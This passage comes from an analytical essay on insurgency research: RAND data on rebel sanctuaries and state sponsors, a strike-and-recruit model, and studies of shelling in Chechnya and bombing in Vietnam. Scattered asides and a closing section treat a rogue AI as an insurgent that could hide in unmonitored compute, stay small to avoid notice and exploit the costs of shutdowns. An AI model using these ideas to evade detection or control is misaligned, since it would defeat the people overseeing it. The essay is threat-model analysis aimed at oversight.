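Al-Qaeda in Iraq had internal sanctuaries too, but no foreign army to protect them. It shared control of Fallujah with other insurgents for much of 2004, until American forces retook the city that November. It then relied on desert and farmland elsewhere in Anbar province until 2007, when American troops and local militias forced it out. RAND links the group's defeat in Anbar more closely to the loss of these places than to anything that happened on the Syrian border. The group also lost local support at about the same time, as described earlier, so it is difficult to say how much each loss contributed.

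### Guerrillas without bases

Mao thought guerrillas could fight for a while without a rear area but could not last long without bases. Some later revolutionaries disagreed. Che Guevara, the Argentine who fought beside Castro in Cuba, accepted that a new movement needed a few inaccessible positions, but he wanted his fighters to keep moving and thought static bases led to stagnation. He also advised rebels on a friendly government's territory to behave as if they were in a hostile camp. Carlos Marighella, a Brazilian communist, went further and proposed that urban guerrillas work in small separate groups, with no rear area and nothing more permanent than a weapons workshop in a house.

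Their distrust was reasonable, because a base gives the army a target and a host country can close it. In the Greek civil war, the army captured the communists' fixed positions in the mountains, and Tito closed their camps in Yugoslavia.

But neither approach succeeded. Guevara began a guerrilla campaign in Bolivia in 1966 with about fifty fighters. Local peasants did not join him, and some informed on his band. Bolivian soldiers captured and shot him in October 1967. Police in São Paulo killed Marighella in an ambush in November 1969, and the security forces had destroyed his organisation by the mid-1970s. In Uruguay the Tupamaros, who also fought in the city, lost to the army in 1972.

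RAND concludes that Guevara's theories worked in the mountains of Cuba and nowhere else. Even there, the rebels used bases. By 1958 Castro had a headquarters in the Sierra Maestra, and his movement had field hospitals, workshops and a radio station in the mountains.

Guevara had other problems in Bolivia besides the lack of a base. Many of his men were foreigners, and they had studied Quechua, although many people in the area spoke Guaraní. A sanctuary would not have won those people over, but it might have given his band time to recover from its early losses.

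RAND's table includes neither man's campaign, because RAND dropped Brazil's conflict from its list and Guevara's war in Bolivia killed far too few people to qualify. The table also omits Museveni's victory in Uganda, which his army won mainly from bases inside the country. But small bands without sanctuary usually fail before they are large enough for such a list, so their true record is probably worse than 3 wins in 16.

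## Outside sponsors

A country that shelters rebels often gives them money and weapons too, and other governments may help from farther away. Outsiders supported the rebels in 67 of the 89 wars on RAND's 2010 list, and a foreign state was among the supporters in 52 of those. Rebels who kept a state sponsor to the end won most of their wars, while rebels with no outside help almost never won. But sponsors choose whom to back and when to leave, so some of that gap may exist because they backed rebels who were likely to win anyway.

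### What outsiders give, and why

RAND's *Trends in Outside Support for Insurgent Movements* (2001) rated the support rebels get from different kinds of outsiders. States were a significant source of money, arms, training, safe haven, diplomatic backing and even troops. Diasporas mattered mainly for money. Tamils abroad helped fund the Tamil Tigers, for instance, and Irish Americans helped fund the Provisional IRA. Refugees and other non-state groups gave less of everything.

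Foreigners made up a large share of the rebels' fighters in eight of the finished wars on RAND's 2010 list, and the rebels won six of these and lost one. But three of the six victories were in Indochina, where the winners were North Vietnam's army or its allies. Al-Qaeda supported one side in four finished wars, and that side won two of them.

Governments have long used rebels against their enemies. Salehyan, in *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations* (2010), calls this one of the most common strategies for confronting a hostile state. Arming rebels is cheaper than invading and less likely to start an open war. According to Rubin and Malone, sponsors may want to force a concession, weaken a rival's army or please voters who have ethnic kin across the border. Rhodesia and South Africa helped create Renamo because Mozambique was supporting movements that fought them.

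A sponsor can get what it wants without the rebels winning. A government that hopes to tie down a rival's army may even prefer a long war to a quick victory.

### Results with and without a sponsor

RAND recorded whether each movement had a state sponsor and whether that support stopped before the war ended:

| Outside support for the rebels | Rebels won | Government won | Mixed | Ongoing in 2006 | Rebel win rate, decided cases | Rebel win rate, mixed outcomes included |
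|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State support that lasted | 19 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 86% | 70% |
| State support that ended | 2 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 20% | 12% |
| All with state support | 21 | 11 | 12 | 8 | 66% | 48% |
| Non-state support only | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 44% | 33% |
| None | 1 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 8% | 6% |

Among decided cases, rebels won 21 of 32 with state support, 4 of 9 with only non-state support, and 1 of 13 with none. Among the state-supported cases, rebels won 19 of 22 when the support lasted and 2 of 10 when it ended.

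RAND's text gives two conflicting figures for rebels who had no support, three wins out of 18 in one place and only one win in another. The table supports the lower figure, with one win in 17 finished wars. Even three in 18 would be less than half the average rate.

Wars against colonial or white minority rule can't explain why movements with lasting state support won so often. Rebels won eight of those wars. Even if all eight winners had such support, supported movements still won 11 of their other 14 decided cases, or 79 percent.

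State support has the most reliable weight in RAND's forecasting model. Its weight is 0.590, almost four times its standard error of 0.148. The next most reliable weight, for rebel terror, is 2.2 times its standard error. The weight for wars over independence or majority rule is larger, but its standard error is 0.66, so it could easily be due to chance.

However, the model is probably wrong about what happens when a sponsor leaves. Its coding implies that rebels who lose a sponsor do worse than rebels who never had one, but in the table the two groups have the same average outcome. On the model's scale, which runs from 0 for a rebel victory to 3 for a government victory, both average 2.24, while wars with lasting support average 0.70. These averages don't account for other differences between the wars.

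### Do sponsors pick winners?

Sponsors could produce most of this pattern by backing likely winners, even if their help never changed the outcome of a war. In a hypothetical set of 100 movements, 50 are strong and win 80 percent of the time, and 50 are weak and win 20 percent of the time. Foreign states can tell roughly which is which, so they back 40 of the strong and 10 of the weak, but their help has no effect. The sponsored movements still win 34 times out of 50 (68 percent), while the others win 16 out of 50 (32 percent).

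Now suppose that sponsors abandon ten movements that seem to be failing, and eight of them lose. Of the 40 movements that kept their sponsor, 32 (80 percent) will have won, compared with 2 of the 10 that were abandoned (20 percent). RAND's real figures are 86 and 20 percent.

Sponsors look for strength. The American rebels' victory at Saratoga in 1777 helped persuade France, which had been hesitating, to support them openly. In 1979 American analysts deciding which Afghan rebels to help favoured those with a record of military success. Rubin and Malone's finding about combat veterans and political wings, described earlier, fits this pattern, although ethnic kin in a neighbouring state or a major power also made sponsorship more likely.

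*Explaining External Support for Insurgent Groups* (Salehyan, Gleditsch and Cunningham, 2011) found that states were most likely to support moderately strong rebel groups. Supporting very weak rebels is unlikely to achieve much, and very strong ones have less reason to accept a sponsor's conditions. Rebels were also more likely to get support when the government had foreign backing, which presumably makes a war harder for them to win. Because sponsors choose whom to support, sponsorship could look less useful than it is in some wars and more useful in others.

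RAND's model can't settle the matter. It accounts for the government's strength and popularity but doesn't measure how many fighters the rebels had or how competent they were, and sponsors look for both.

Rubin and Malone's data are better suited to the problem because they include groups that never reached civil war. Of the 328 groups with a state sponsor, 169 (52 percent) reached civil war, compared with 91 of the 946 without one (10 percent). Rubin and Malone then predicted which groups would escalate, and scored each set of predictions by how often it ranked a group that escalated above one that did not. Guessing would score 0.5. Sponsorship alone scored 0.72, the traits that attract sponsors scored 0.897, and the two together scored 0.921. Because adding sponsorship to those traits improved the score only slightly, Rubin and Malone concluded that sponsorship adds little.

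Their other test gives the opposite result. Sponsored groups were more likely to escalate than their recorded traits would predict. Adding sponsorship to the traits cut the model's deviance, a measure of how badly it fits the data, from 782 to 692. If sponsorship were unrelated to escalation once the traits were known, a fall of more than about 4 would be unusual. Rubin and Malone write that the improvement was not significant, but by the usual test for this kind of model it was highly significant.

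That still doesn't prove that sponsorship caused the escalation, because the data don't record when support began. Rubin and Malone cite a count by the political scientist Belgin San-Akca, in which 81 of 126 sponsored groups that fought civil wars had received support before their conflict killed 25 people. The other 45 were already at war when they first received support. The UCDP External Support Dataset, which covers 1975 to 2017, records support year by year and could help establish the timing. But it includes only conflicts that had passed a threshold of violence, so it can't show what sponsorship did for groups that never reached it.

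It is hard to tell whether rebels lose because their sponsor leaves or the sponsor leaves because the rebels are losing. Timing also distorts comparisons between rebels who kept their sponsors and rebels who lost them, because rebels who win tend to win early, so their sponsors have less time to lose interest.

The most useful cases are those where a sponsor left for its own reasons. Iran armed the Kurdish rebels in Iraq and sent artillery to support them. In March 1975 (RAND gives the year as 1974) the Shah dropped them in return for a concession on the Iran-Iraq border, and the rebellion collapsed within weeks. The Kurds had been losing ground, but they still held much of the mountains, and Iran's reason for leaving had little to do with how they were fighting. A few cases like this can't show how much losing a sponsor usually matters, but they make it hard to believe that sponsors only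 back groups that are already succeeding.

### What a sponsor costs the rebels

Rebels give up some independence in return for a sponsor's help. Sponsors often insist on knowing how a group is organised, according to Rubin and Malone, and can later use this knowledge to coerce it. Similarly, a state that housed a rogue AI would know which machines to switch off. Rebels may also have to drop aims that their sponsor dislikes, and their opponents can dismiss them as a foreign tool.

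Sponsors have trouble controlling rebels too. Militants whom Pakistan backed in Kashmir kept fighting after December 2001, when Pakistan was trying to calm a crisis with India. Rebel leaders may keep a sponsor's money, or spend it on capturing mines and markets instead of fighting the government. Some sponsors respond by backing one group against its rivals, which can leave the rebels fighting each other.

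Civilians may suffer more when rebels no longer need them. Weinstein argues that easy money attracts recruits who loot. Salehyan, David Siroky and Reed Wood argued in 2014 that foreign funding also gives rebel leaders less reason to win civilians over, because they don't have to collect food and money locally. They thought the danger to civilians was greatest when a group had several sponsors, since no single one could restrain it, and smaller when the sponsor was a democracy or had a strong human rights lobby.

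Sponsorship can also prolong a war, especially when it draws in help for the other side. After a coup in North Yemen in 1962, Egypt sent at least 40,000 soldiers to defend the new republic against supporters of the deposed king. Egyptian aircraft struck across the Saudi border, and in April 1963 Saudi Arabia began to fund the royalists. It never sent troops across the border in force and provided little equipment or training, but its money was enough to bring the war to a stalemate, which lasted until the royalists joined the government in 1970.

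### UNITA and the MPLA

An insurgency may gain more from one lasting sponsor than from many temporary ones. UNITA, the Angolan movement that Jonas Savimbi founded in 1966, received money or arms from at least a dozen governments but never took power. Its rival, the MPLA, relied mainly on the Soviet Union and Cuba and has governed Angola since 1975.

Both movements began by fighting Portugal. China trained Savimbi and 11 of his men and supplied a few weapons, but never sent a sizeable training mission. By 1967 Egypt had become UNITA's main sponsor, but it also gave little. UNITA offended Zambia, one of its backers, by attacking a railway that carried Zambian trade. In 1970 UNITA carried out less than 5 percent of the rebel attacks on Portuguese forces, and in the mid-1970s it probably had between 2,000 and 3,000 fighters.

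After Portugal's dictatorship fell in 1974, Angola's rebel movements turned on each other. France, West Germany and Saudi Arabia sent help to UNITA and its allies, and South Africa invaded to support them in 1975. In response, the Soviet Union sent the MPLA tanks, rockets and aircraft, and Cuba sent thousands of troops. South Africa withdrew, and UNITA soon lost much of its other support.

RAND blames UNITA's failure largely on sponsors who never fully committed themselves. This explanation fits UNITA's first ten years better than the 1980s, when South African troops fought alongside it and the United States supplied it with anti-aircraft missiles. This serious, sustained help kept UNITA in the war, but Cuba also increased its forces, and neither side could win. RAND also speculates that full Chinese backing in 1966 might have brought UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, to power.

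The two movements weren't in the same position, either. From 1975 the MPLA held the capital and the oil revenue, so the Soviet Union and Cuba were helping a government, while UNITA's sponsors were helping rebels. The comparison shows how much a committed ally can do when power is changing hands, but it is weaker evidence about what UNITA could have achieved later with the same help.

Both sides lost most of their outside support when the Cold War ended. UNITA lost an election in 1992, went back to war and funded itself by selling diamonds. It fought on for another ten years, until government soldiers killed Savimbi in February 2002 and his successors agreed to a ceasefire within weeks. UNITA was defeated, but it shows that rebels with their own income can survive for years after losing their sponsors.

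### Rwanda and M23

M23 is a rebel group in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo that has fought both with and without strong foreign support. Soldiers who mutinied against the Congolese army formed it in 2012, and it captured the city of Goma that November. UN investigators reported that Rwanda was helping it, and Western donors suspended some aid to Rwanda. A year later the Congolese army and a new UN combat brigade defeated M23. Rwanda appears to have held back as M23 lost, but the UN brigade had also arrived that year, so it is hard to say whether Rwanda's restraint or the brigade mattered more.

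M23 began fighting again in 2021. It took Goma in January 2025 and Bukavu, the second-largest city in the east, the next month. UN experts estimated that it had about 30,000 fighters in the summer of 2026, according to *UN Reports Growing M23 Force* (2026).

*Violence for Sale* (Behalal, 2026) describes the rebel group M23 as a Rwandan proxy and attributes much of its success to equipment that rebels rarely have. M23 and the Rwandan army have used drones, anti-aircraft systems, electronic warfare tools and precision missiles. Behalal thinks access to minerals and trade routes drives the advance. M23 controls the mines at Rubaya, which produce coltan, an ore used in electronics. Rwanda denies backing M23 and says it is protecting itself from Hutu militias in Congo. It accuses some of the militias' members of taking part in the 1994 genocide.

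Congo has also looked for outside help. Its government relies on local militias, the Ugandan army and private military companies, including one run by Erik Prince, the American founder of Blackwater. Behalal argues that many of these forces also profit from the fighting, so they have little reason to end it.

Diplomacy has not separated M23 from its sponsor. The Congolese government and the rebels signed a framework agreement in Doha on 15 November 2025, and the presidents of Congo and Rwanda signed an accord in Washington on 4 December (Faltot, *Logiques locales, agendas nationaux et manœuvres régionales*, 2026). The Washington accord required both countries to stop supporting armed groups immediately. By July 2026 UN experts had found only limited results, according to allAfrica's *Analyse du nouveau rapport des experts de l'ONU* (2026), and M23 was running its own administration in the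 territory it held.

On 12 October 2026 M23 joined a new coalition under Joseph Kabila, a former president of Congo. The coalition may help M23 look less like a foreign army, but Kabila signed its founding document in Goma, which the rebels hold. New Vision's *DR Congo armed rebellion advances in eastern offensive* (2026) reported a new rebel advance on 9 November. By then the United States had imposed sanctions on Rwanda's defence ministry.

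In early December the rebels took the town of Luvungi and moved towards the city of Uvira, while at least 6,000 people fled to Burundi. An analyst quoted in ABC News' *Congo's rebel violence rages on* (2026) thought the sanctions had not brought peace.

Rubin and Malone cite research which found that Rwanda used its support in the first war to influence M23's violence, and that this damaged the group's reputation in Congo. More recently, M23 has forced people to join because it lacked volunteers. *Death Was Everywhere*, a Human Rights Watch investigation (De Montjoye 2026), documents mass round-ups, forced recruitment, torture and killings between mid-2024 and December 2025 by M23 fighters backed by Rwandan soldiers. An unpopular movement can evidently expand a long way with a neighbour's weapons and troops, but it is less clear that M23 could hold its cities if Rwanda left.

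### When outsiders help the government

Governments also get foreign help, but in RAND's data it did little for them:

| Foreign help to the government | Rebels won | Government won | Mixed | Ongoing in 2006 | Rebel win rate, decided cases | Rebel win rate, mixed outcomes included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troops or air support | 5 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 56% | 29% |
| Money or advisers only | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 67% | 50% |
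| None | 17 | 22 | 9 | 12 | 44% | 35% |

(RAND's table has one ongoing war too many.)

Governments with foreign troops or air support won 4 of 9 decided cases, while those without significant foreign help won 22 of 39. The clearest difference is that 8 of the 17 finished wars with foreign forces on the government's side had mixed outcomes, compared with 9 of the 48 without significant foreign help.

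These figures probably make foreign help to governments look less effective than it is. A government that is winning seldom asks another country for soldiers, so foreign armies tend to join wars that are already going badly. Sponsors of rebels, by contrast, can wait to see which groups look promising before supporting them.

RAND also suggests that too much help can leave a government's own forces unable to fight alone. South Vietnam had the support of more than 530,000 American troops in 1968 and almost none five years later. The United States then also cut its financial aid, and by late 1974 a fifth of South Vietnam's air force was grounded for lack of fuel and spare parts. North Vietnam, which still had Chinese and Soviet supplies, won in April 1975.

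A sponsor's money can matter more than its soldiers once the government it supports has an army of its own. When Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, many observers expected the Afghan communist government to fall within months. The Soviet Union kept sending cash, fuel and weapons, and the government survived until April 1992, a few months after those deliveries stopped.

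## How governments suppress insurgencies, and why force can feed them

A government with plenty of soldiers and money can still make an insurgency worse. Soldiers who can't tell rebels from villagers kill both, and some of the survivors may join the rebels for revenge or protection. Whether force shrinks a rebel group depends on how often it hits rebels rather than civilians, and how many recruits each mistake creates.

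### A model of strikes and recruits

Moshe Kress and Roberto Szechtman of the US Naval Postgraduate School built a mathematical model of this problem in 2009. According to *Mathematical Model Shows Why Defeating Insurgent Groups Like Taliban is So Difficult* (2009), a summary by the journal's publisher, INFORMS, the model implies that even a government with good intelligence may only be able to contain an insurgency, not defeat it.

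A simplified version shows why. Suppose that each strike hits one person. A share m of the strikes hits insurgents, the rest hit civilians, and each civilian hit leads r people to join the insurgents. Then

monthly change in members = strikes × [r × (1 − m) − m]

The group shrinks only if its losses, m, exceed its recruits, r × (1 − m), which is the same as saying that

m > r / (1 + r)

Badly aimed strikes will sometimes hit an insurgent by luck, but this hardly matters while insurgents are a tiny part of the population.

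Suppose the army makes 100 strikes a month and r is 0.25, so every four civilians hit produce one recruit. The break-even value of m is then 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.20. At that level the army hits 20 insurgents and 80 civilians, and 20 recruits replace the 20 members lost. If m is 0.30, the group loses 30 members and gains 17.5, so it shrinks by 12.5 a month. If m is 0.10, it loses 10 and gains 22.5, so it grows by 12.5 a month.

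In practice, m is likely to fall as the group shrinks, because fewer insurgents leave fewer traces and fewer people know one. Suppose m = I / (I + 400), where I is the number of insurgents:

| Insurgents | Share of strikes that hit insurgents (m) | Insurgents hit per month | Recruits per month | Monthly change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.50 | 50 | 12.5 | −37.5 |
| 200 | 0.33 | 33.3 | 16.7 | −16.7 |
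| 100 | 0.20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 11.1 | 22.2 | +11.1 |
| 25 | 0.06 | 5.9 | 23.5 | +17.6 |

Whether a group starts larger or smaller, it ends up with 100 members. The army then hits 20 insurgents and 80 civilians every month, but the group stays the same size. In this way, force can contain an insurgency without eradicating it.

More strikes don't shrink the group. Doubling them to 200 a month doubles both the losses and the recruits, so the group still settles at 100 members, but twice as many civilians suffer. The group settles at 400 × r members, so halving r, perhaps by compensating families or using smaller weapons, would bring it down to 50. Better intelligence would also shrink the group.

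The simplified model favours the government in some ways. Its insurgents never kill a soldier, and people join them only in response to harm to civilians. But it assumes that strikes never frighten anyone out of joining, which may be wrong.

Governments hunting a rogue AI could face a milder version of this problem. Shutting down a data centre would harm its legitimate users, who would be more likely to oppose further shutdowns than to side with the AI.

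### Why small groups die anyway

According to the table, a group of 25 should grow quickly, yet most small groups fail early. One reason is that the model uses averages, and a single piece of bad luck can wipe out a small group. Suppose ten rebels sleep in one camp, and the army has a 10 percent chance of finding it each month. They have only a 28 percent chance of lasting a year, even if they gain recruits every month they survive.

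Governments also rarely use a hundred strikes a month against a few dozen people. They are more likely to send the police, who can question or release a suspect before doing serious harm. Suppose the police make five arrests a month, four of them correct, and every four wrongful arrests produce one recruit on average. A group of 30 then loses a net 3.75 members a month and is gone in eight months. This fits Jones and Libicki's finding that police and intelligence services ended far more terrorist groups than armies did.

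Informers matter most, because one tip can expose an entire new group. In the model, m then jumps from near 0 to near 1. The model therefore applies best to groups that have already drawn in the army and learned to hide from it.

### Shelling in Chechnya

The model's central premise is that harming civilians produces insurgents. The best-known evidence against it comes from *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall, 2009), a study of Russian artillery fire on Chechen villages between 2000 and 2005.

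The effect of shelling is usually hard to measure because armies shell the places where rebels are most active. Lyall therefore chose two Russian bases whose fire was close to random. Gunners at Shali, who carried out 71 percent of the 159 strikes in the study, followed a doctrine of shelling at irregular times and places to make movement dangerous. At Khankala, most of the shelling was accidental or done by drunken soldiers. A Russian commander described soldiers who got drunk, fired a few shells, claimed combat pay and got drunk again. The strikes killed at least 265 people and wounded 368.

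Lyall matched each strike on a village with a similar village that was not shelled at the time. The pairs were alike in population, poverty, altitude, Russian garrisons and recent rebel attacks, among other things. He then counted rebel attacks in the 90 days before and after each strike. The average fell from 2.11 to 1.50 in the shelled villages and from 2.15 to 2.05 in the others. The shelled villages therefore averaged 0.51 fewer attacks than expected from the comparison, a drop of 24 percent, with a margin of error from about 8 to 40 percent.

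Attacks fell by about 7 percent in villages near the shelled ones and by 6 percent in villages near those that weren't shelled, so the rebels don't seem to have moved next door. They also don't seem to have been waiting to take revenge. If an attack followed a strike, it was most likely to come within two weeks, and the chance of a first attack declined after that.

Lyall suggests that villagers blamed the rebels for drawing shellfire onto their homes and pressed them to stop attacking. Villagers elsewhere have petitioned rebels, formed militias against them or sided with the government. Rebels who need food and shelter from a village have reason to listen.

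Lyall had data on attacks but not on who joined the rebels, so shelling may still have produced recruits. A young man whose brother died in a strike might train for months before he fought, or fight in another district. Lyall thinks such movement was limited because Chechen rebels mostly organised by village, but he warns against extending a 90-day result to the outcome of a war. He also couldn't compare shelling with a gentler approach, because the Russian army didn't try to win people over.

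### Bombing in Vietnam

*Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011) reached the opposite conclusion. The study covered 10,075 South Vietnamese hamlets, or small settlements, between July and December 1969. American officers living in the districts had filled in detailed questionnaires about each hamlet. The US authorities used the answers to rate each hamlet on a five-point scale, from full government control to full control by the communist insurgents, the Viet Cong. Pilots' reports showed where bombs had fallen.

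American aircraft bombed hamlets under full Viet Cong control about ten times as often as those under full government control. Kocher and colleagues therefore compared hamlets that had started at the same level in July. They counted a hamlet as bombed if at least one air attack fell within two kilometres of its centre in September, and they checked who controlled it in December:

| Control in July 1969 | Bombed hamlets under full or moderate Viet Cong control in December | Other hamlets under full or moderate Viet Cong control in December |
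|---|---|---|
| Government, fully | 0 of 10 (0%) | 7 of 1,093 (1%) |
| Government, moderately | 11 of 135 (8%) | 87 of 2,730 (3%) |
| Contested | 53 of 249 (21%) | 503 of 2,912 (17%) |
| Viet Cong, moderately | 130 of 213 (61%) | 1,011 of 2,024 (50%) |
| Viet Cong, fully | 267 of 289 (92%) | 354 of 420 (84%) |

The difference is clearest among hamlets that the Viet Cong fully controlled in July. By December, 74 percent of the bombed hamlets were still under full Viet Cong control, compared with 51 percent of those not bombed. The government was gaining ground across the country in late 1969, so bombing seems to have slowed its progress rather than caused an overall retreat.

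Kocher and colleagues attribute this partly to people joining the rebels for protection, because staying out of the rebellion doesn't keep anyone safe from bombs. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for much of the war, later acknowledged that bomber crews could hardly tell Viet Cong supporters from their opponents.

Even among hamlets with the same rating, aircraft may have bombed those where the Viet Cong were strongest. To reduce this problem, Kocher and colleagues matched bombed hamlets with others of similar size, wealth, terrain and remoteness, in districts where the Viet Cong were about equally strong. In the matched data, bombing increased a hamlet's chance of staying under full Viet Cong control by about 13 percentage points, which is still large but smaller than the raw gap of 23 points.

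They also tried a more ambitious method, which is less believable than the matched comparison. They used control in July and August to predict bombing in September, then tested whether hamlets with more predicted bombing were under stronger Viet Cong control in December. This works only if, after accounting for September's rating, the earlier ratings have no connection with control in December except through the bombing. One version estimates the effect of being bombed at 9.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5, which is impossible. Ratings of a secret organisation contain errors, so the July and August ratings probably hold information that September's missed, which the method wrongly attributes to the bombing.

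A further study, by the economists Dell and Querubin, supports this. A formula that helped American planners choose targets rounded each hamlet's score, so two almost identical hamlets with scores of 2.49 and 2.51, for example, would fall into different categories. This let Dell and Querubin compare similar hamlets that faced different amounts of bombing. They found that bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity and weakened local government. They also compared neighbouring military regions and found that a strategy of overwhelming firepower probably led to more insurgent attacks than one that tried harder to win people over.

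### Why the results differ

Kocher and colleagues think the results may differ partly because Lyall counted attacks while they measured control. Rebels who fully control a village have little reason to attack anyone there, so a fall in attacks can mean that they are winning. That is unlikely in Chechnya, where the number of active fighters fell from more than 10,000 at the start of the war to between 500 and 750 in 2005. Dell and Querubin found that bombing increased both insurgents' military activity and their political strength, so the choice of measure can't account for the whole difference.

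The other explanation is more convincing. Chechen rebels were locals in small village groups, and their neighbours could put pressure on them. The Viet Cong were a disciplined party with support from North Vietnam, so a hamlet that wanted them to leave could do little to make them go. People who can't get rid of the rebels gain nothing by blaming them for the bombs. If that is right, r varies, and will tend to be lower where civilians can restrain the rebels.

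The amount of force may matter too. Inkstick's *A Desert Called Peace Part II* describes work by the political scientist Yuri Zhukov, who examined 35,130 incidents of government violence and 9,451 of rebel violence in Chechnya between 2000 and 2012, and then data from 71 other countries. He theorizes that a government does worst when it uses enough repression to anger people but not enough to destroy the rebels' ability to fight back.

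The theory that repression works only above some threshold of violence could explain why very brutal campaigns sometimes end rebellions, but it is of little use to a government deciding what to do. It would have to count the enormous American bombing of Vietnam as too little force. Without a way to measure the threshold in advance, any failure can be put down to insufficient force. Governments also use more violence where they expect more trouble, which makes moderate repression look less effective than it is.

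### Winning phases and losing wars

Repression can work for a while and then fail. RAND's *Keys to Successful Counterinsurgency Campaigns Explored* (2010) examined 30 insurgencies and found that governments often gained the upper hand in one phase of a war through repression, but most of those phases came before an eventual defeat, as in Somalia, Burundi, Tajikistan and Kosovo.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. By RAND's count, governments lost 22 of the 30 wars, so most phases of any kind came before a defeat. To blame repression, RAND would have to show that governments lost more often after winning a phase by repression than after winning one in other ways.

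Only two of the eight governments that won, Turkey and Croatia, used escalating repression and collective punishment in the decisive phase, and both also did many things that RAND considers good practice. A government can therefore win without such repression, although two cases out of eight are too few to show how much it harms a government's chances.

Democracies' record supports this too. In RAND's list of 89 insurgencies, democracies won all nine of their decided cases, while autocracies won 19 of 33, colonial governments 2 of 8, and democracies in name only 1 of 7. (RAND's table has three government wins too many, so one of these figures may be slightly high.) The political scientist Gil Merom argues that democracies lose small wars because they can't bring themselves to be brutal enough, but his argument is mainly about democracies fighting abroad, and RAND did not count the United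 States as the government in Vietnam. Democracies also tend to be richer and better run, which may explain their success better than restraint does.

### How many soldiers it takes

Military planners have also looked for the minimum force a government needs to suppress an insurgency. The most popular figure comes from James Quinlivan, a RAND researcher who in 1995 proposed 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants. At that ratio, a country of 30 million people would need 600,000. The historian John McGrath later put the figure at about 13 per 1,000.

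There are many exceptions. France had more than 20 per 1,000 in Algeria and still left. India restored order in Punjab in the 1990s with fewer than ten, although the police there were also notorious for torture and secret killings. Jeffrey Friedman examined 171 counterinsurgency campaigns since the First World War and found in 2011 that governments with larger forces did somewhat better, but that no number, including 20 per 1,000, reliably separated success from failure.

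The ratio of soldiers to insurgents is no better a guide. RAND found that governments with at least nine times as many fighters as the insurgents usually did well, and advised against fighting with only one or two times as many. But Britain had 110 soldiers for every insurgent in Cyprus and failed to keep the island. In the same decade, Indonesia defeated the Islamist movement Darul Islam with never more than three soldiers for every insurgent. It used villagers as guards and to help surround the rebels. A high ratio may also be a result of winning, because it rises when insurgents desert or die. By 1960 France had 500,000 troops in Algeria, and only a few thousand insurgents were still active inside the country.

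Counts of security forces are often unreliable. In March 2004 Iraq had 205,700 security personnel on paper. Nearly 74,000 of them were building guards, many of whom didn't turn up for work, and some of the police were helping the insurgents. Adding the foreign troops in Iraq and Kuwait brings the total to nearly 400,000, but that is a poor measure of how many people could find and arrest an insurgent. In 2007 the total reached 610,000, which was above 20 per 1,000 residents, and violence fell sharply. But by then many Sunni tribesmen had changed sides, and RAND asks whether they should count as soldiers too.

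Governments often add manpower by raising local defence forces, whose members know who doesn't belong. In RAND's data, governments that ran vigorous civil-defence patrols did only slightly better than the rest, winning 12 of 21 decided cases (57 percent) compared with 16 of 33 (48 percent). Persuading captured insurgents to change sides, as Britain did in Kenya, made no obvious difference. Governments that did so won five wars and lost four.

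### Removing leaders

Killing or capturing a leader can damage a group more than losing dozens of ordinary fighters. RAND recorded whether each insurgency had a dominant military leader and whether the government removed him:

| Rebels' dominant military leader | Rebels won | Government won | Mixed | Ongoing in 2006 | Rebel win rate, decided cases | Rebel win rate, mixed outcomes included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
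| Removed | 3 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 27% | 27% |
| Not removed | 15 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 71% | 54% |
| No dominant leader | 8 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 36% | 24% |

(RAND's text puts the number of wars in the middle row at 33, but the table gives 30.)

Governments won 8 of the 11 decided cases in which they removed the rebel leader, and 6 of the 21 in which they didn't. If removing leaders made no difference, a gap that large would appear about 3% of the time. Rebels who lost a dominant leader did roughly as well as rebels who never had one, as one would expect if the leader was the source of their advantage.

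But a winning army is also more likely to catch the enemy's commander. When Angolan soldiers killed Jonas Savimbi in 2002, his movement was already close to defeat. The capture of Abimael Guzmán, who led Shining Path in Peru, is better evidence that removing a leader can weaken an insurgency. When police found him in Lima in September 1992, his followers were still setting off large bombs in the city. Violence fell to a manageable level after his arrest, though the movement revived on a smaller scale about ten years later. Guzmán had built Shining Path around himself. The Taliban had a clearer system for replacing leaders, which helped them survive Akhtar Mansour's death.

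Removing a political leader seems to achieve less. RAND notes that many colonial and white minority governments did this with little success. South Africa imprisoned Nelson Mandela for 27 years, and he became president four years after his release.

Attempts to kill leaders can also create new recruits. RAND found that governments that attacked insurgent leaders aggressively nearly always killed civilians or provoked some other backlash, including in Iraq, Afghanistan, Algeria and Northern Ireland. In the model, a strike on a leader is worthwhile only if losing him hurts the group more than the new recruits help it. Police arrested Guzmán without firing a shot, so they didn't have to weigh the benefit of removing him against the recruits a strike might create.

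### Responding late

An insurgency is easiest to defeat before it has grown, but governments often fail to act that early. Some mistake the first attacks for banditry, while others see the threat and don't much care. According to RAND, leaders who are unmoved by violence against peasants may act only when they sense a threat to their own survival, as in Greece in the late 1940s.

RAND suggests that powerful insurgents can frighten a government into a serious effort, so strength can work against them. In RAND's data, insurgents whom analysts rated as highly competent won 4 of 10 decided cases, compared with 18 of 36 for those rated medium and 4 of 8 for those rated low. This is surprising because hindsight should have made winners look more competent, but ten cases are too few to show that competence is a disadvantage.

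The Tamil Tigers may have made this mistake. They already ran much of northern Sri Lanka like their own state when they walked out of peace talks in 2003, confident of their military strength. The government rebuilt its army and destroyed them in 2009.

Waiting is still risky for a government, because by the time it acts the rebels may have a sanctuary, a sponsor and thousands of fighters. A rogue AI could benefit from the same neglect if it stayed small and did little visible damage. In that case, governments would have to look for it before they had an obvious reason to.

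## Unmonitored compute as a sanctuary for a rogue AI

A government looking for a small rogue AI would mostly have to search data centres. The AI's best equivalent of an insurgent group's safe border valley is compute that nobody monitors.

### What a safe area would do for an AI

Guerrillas use a safe area to live, recover from defeats, train and plan. A rogue AI would first need somewhere to keep running because, unlike a guerrilla in hiding, it can do nothing when no machine is running it. It needs chips and electricity constantly, and somebody pays for both, so there is nearly always someone who could notice.

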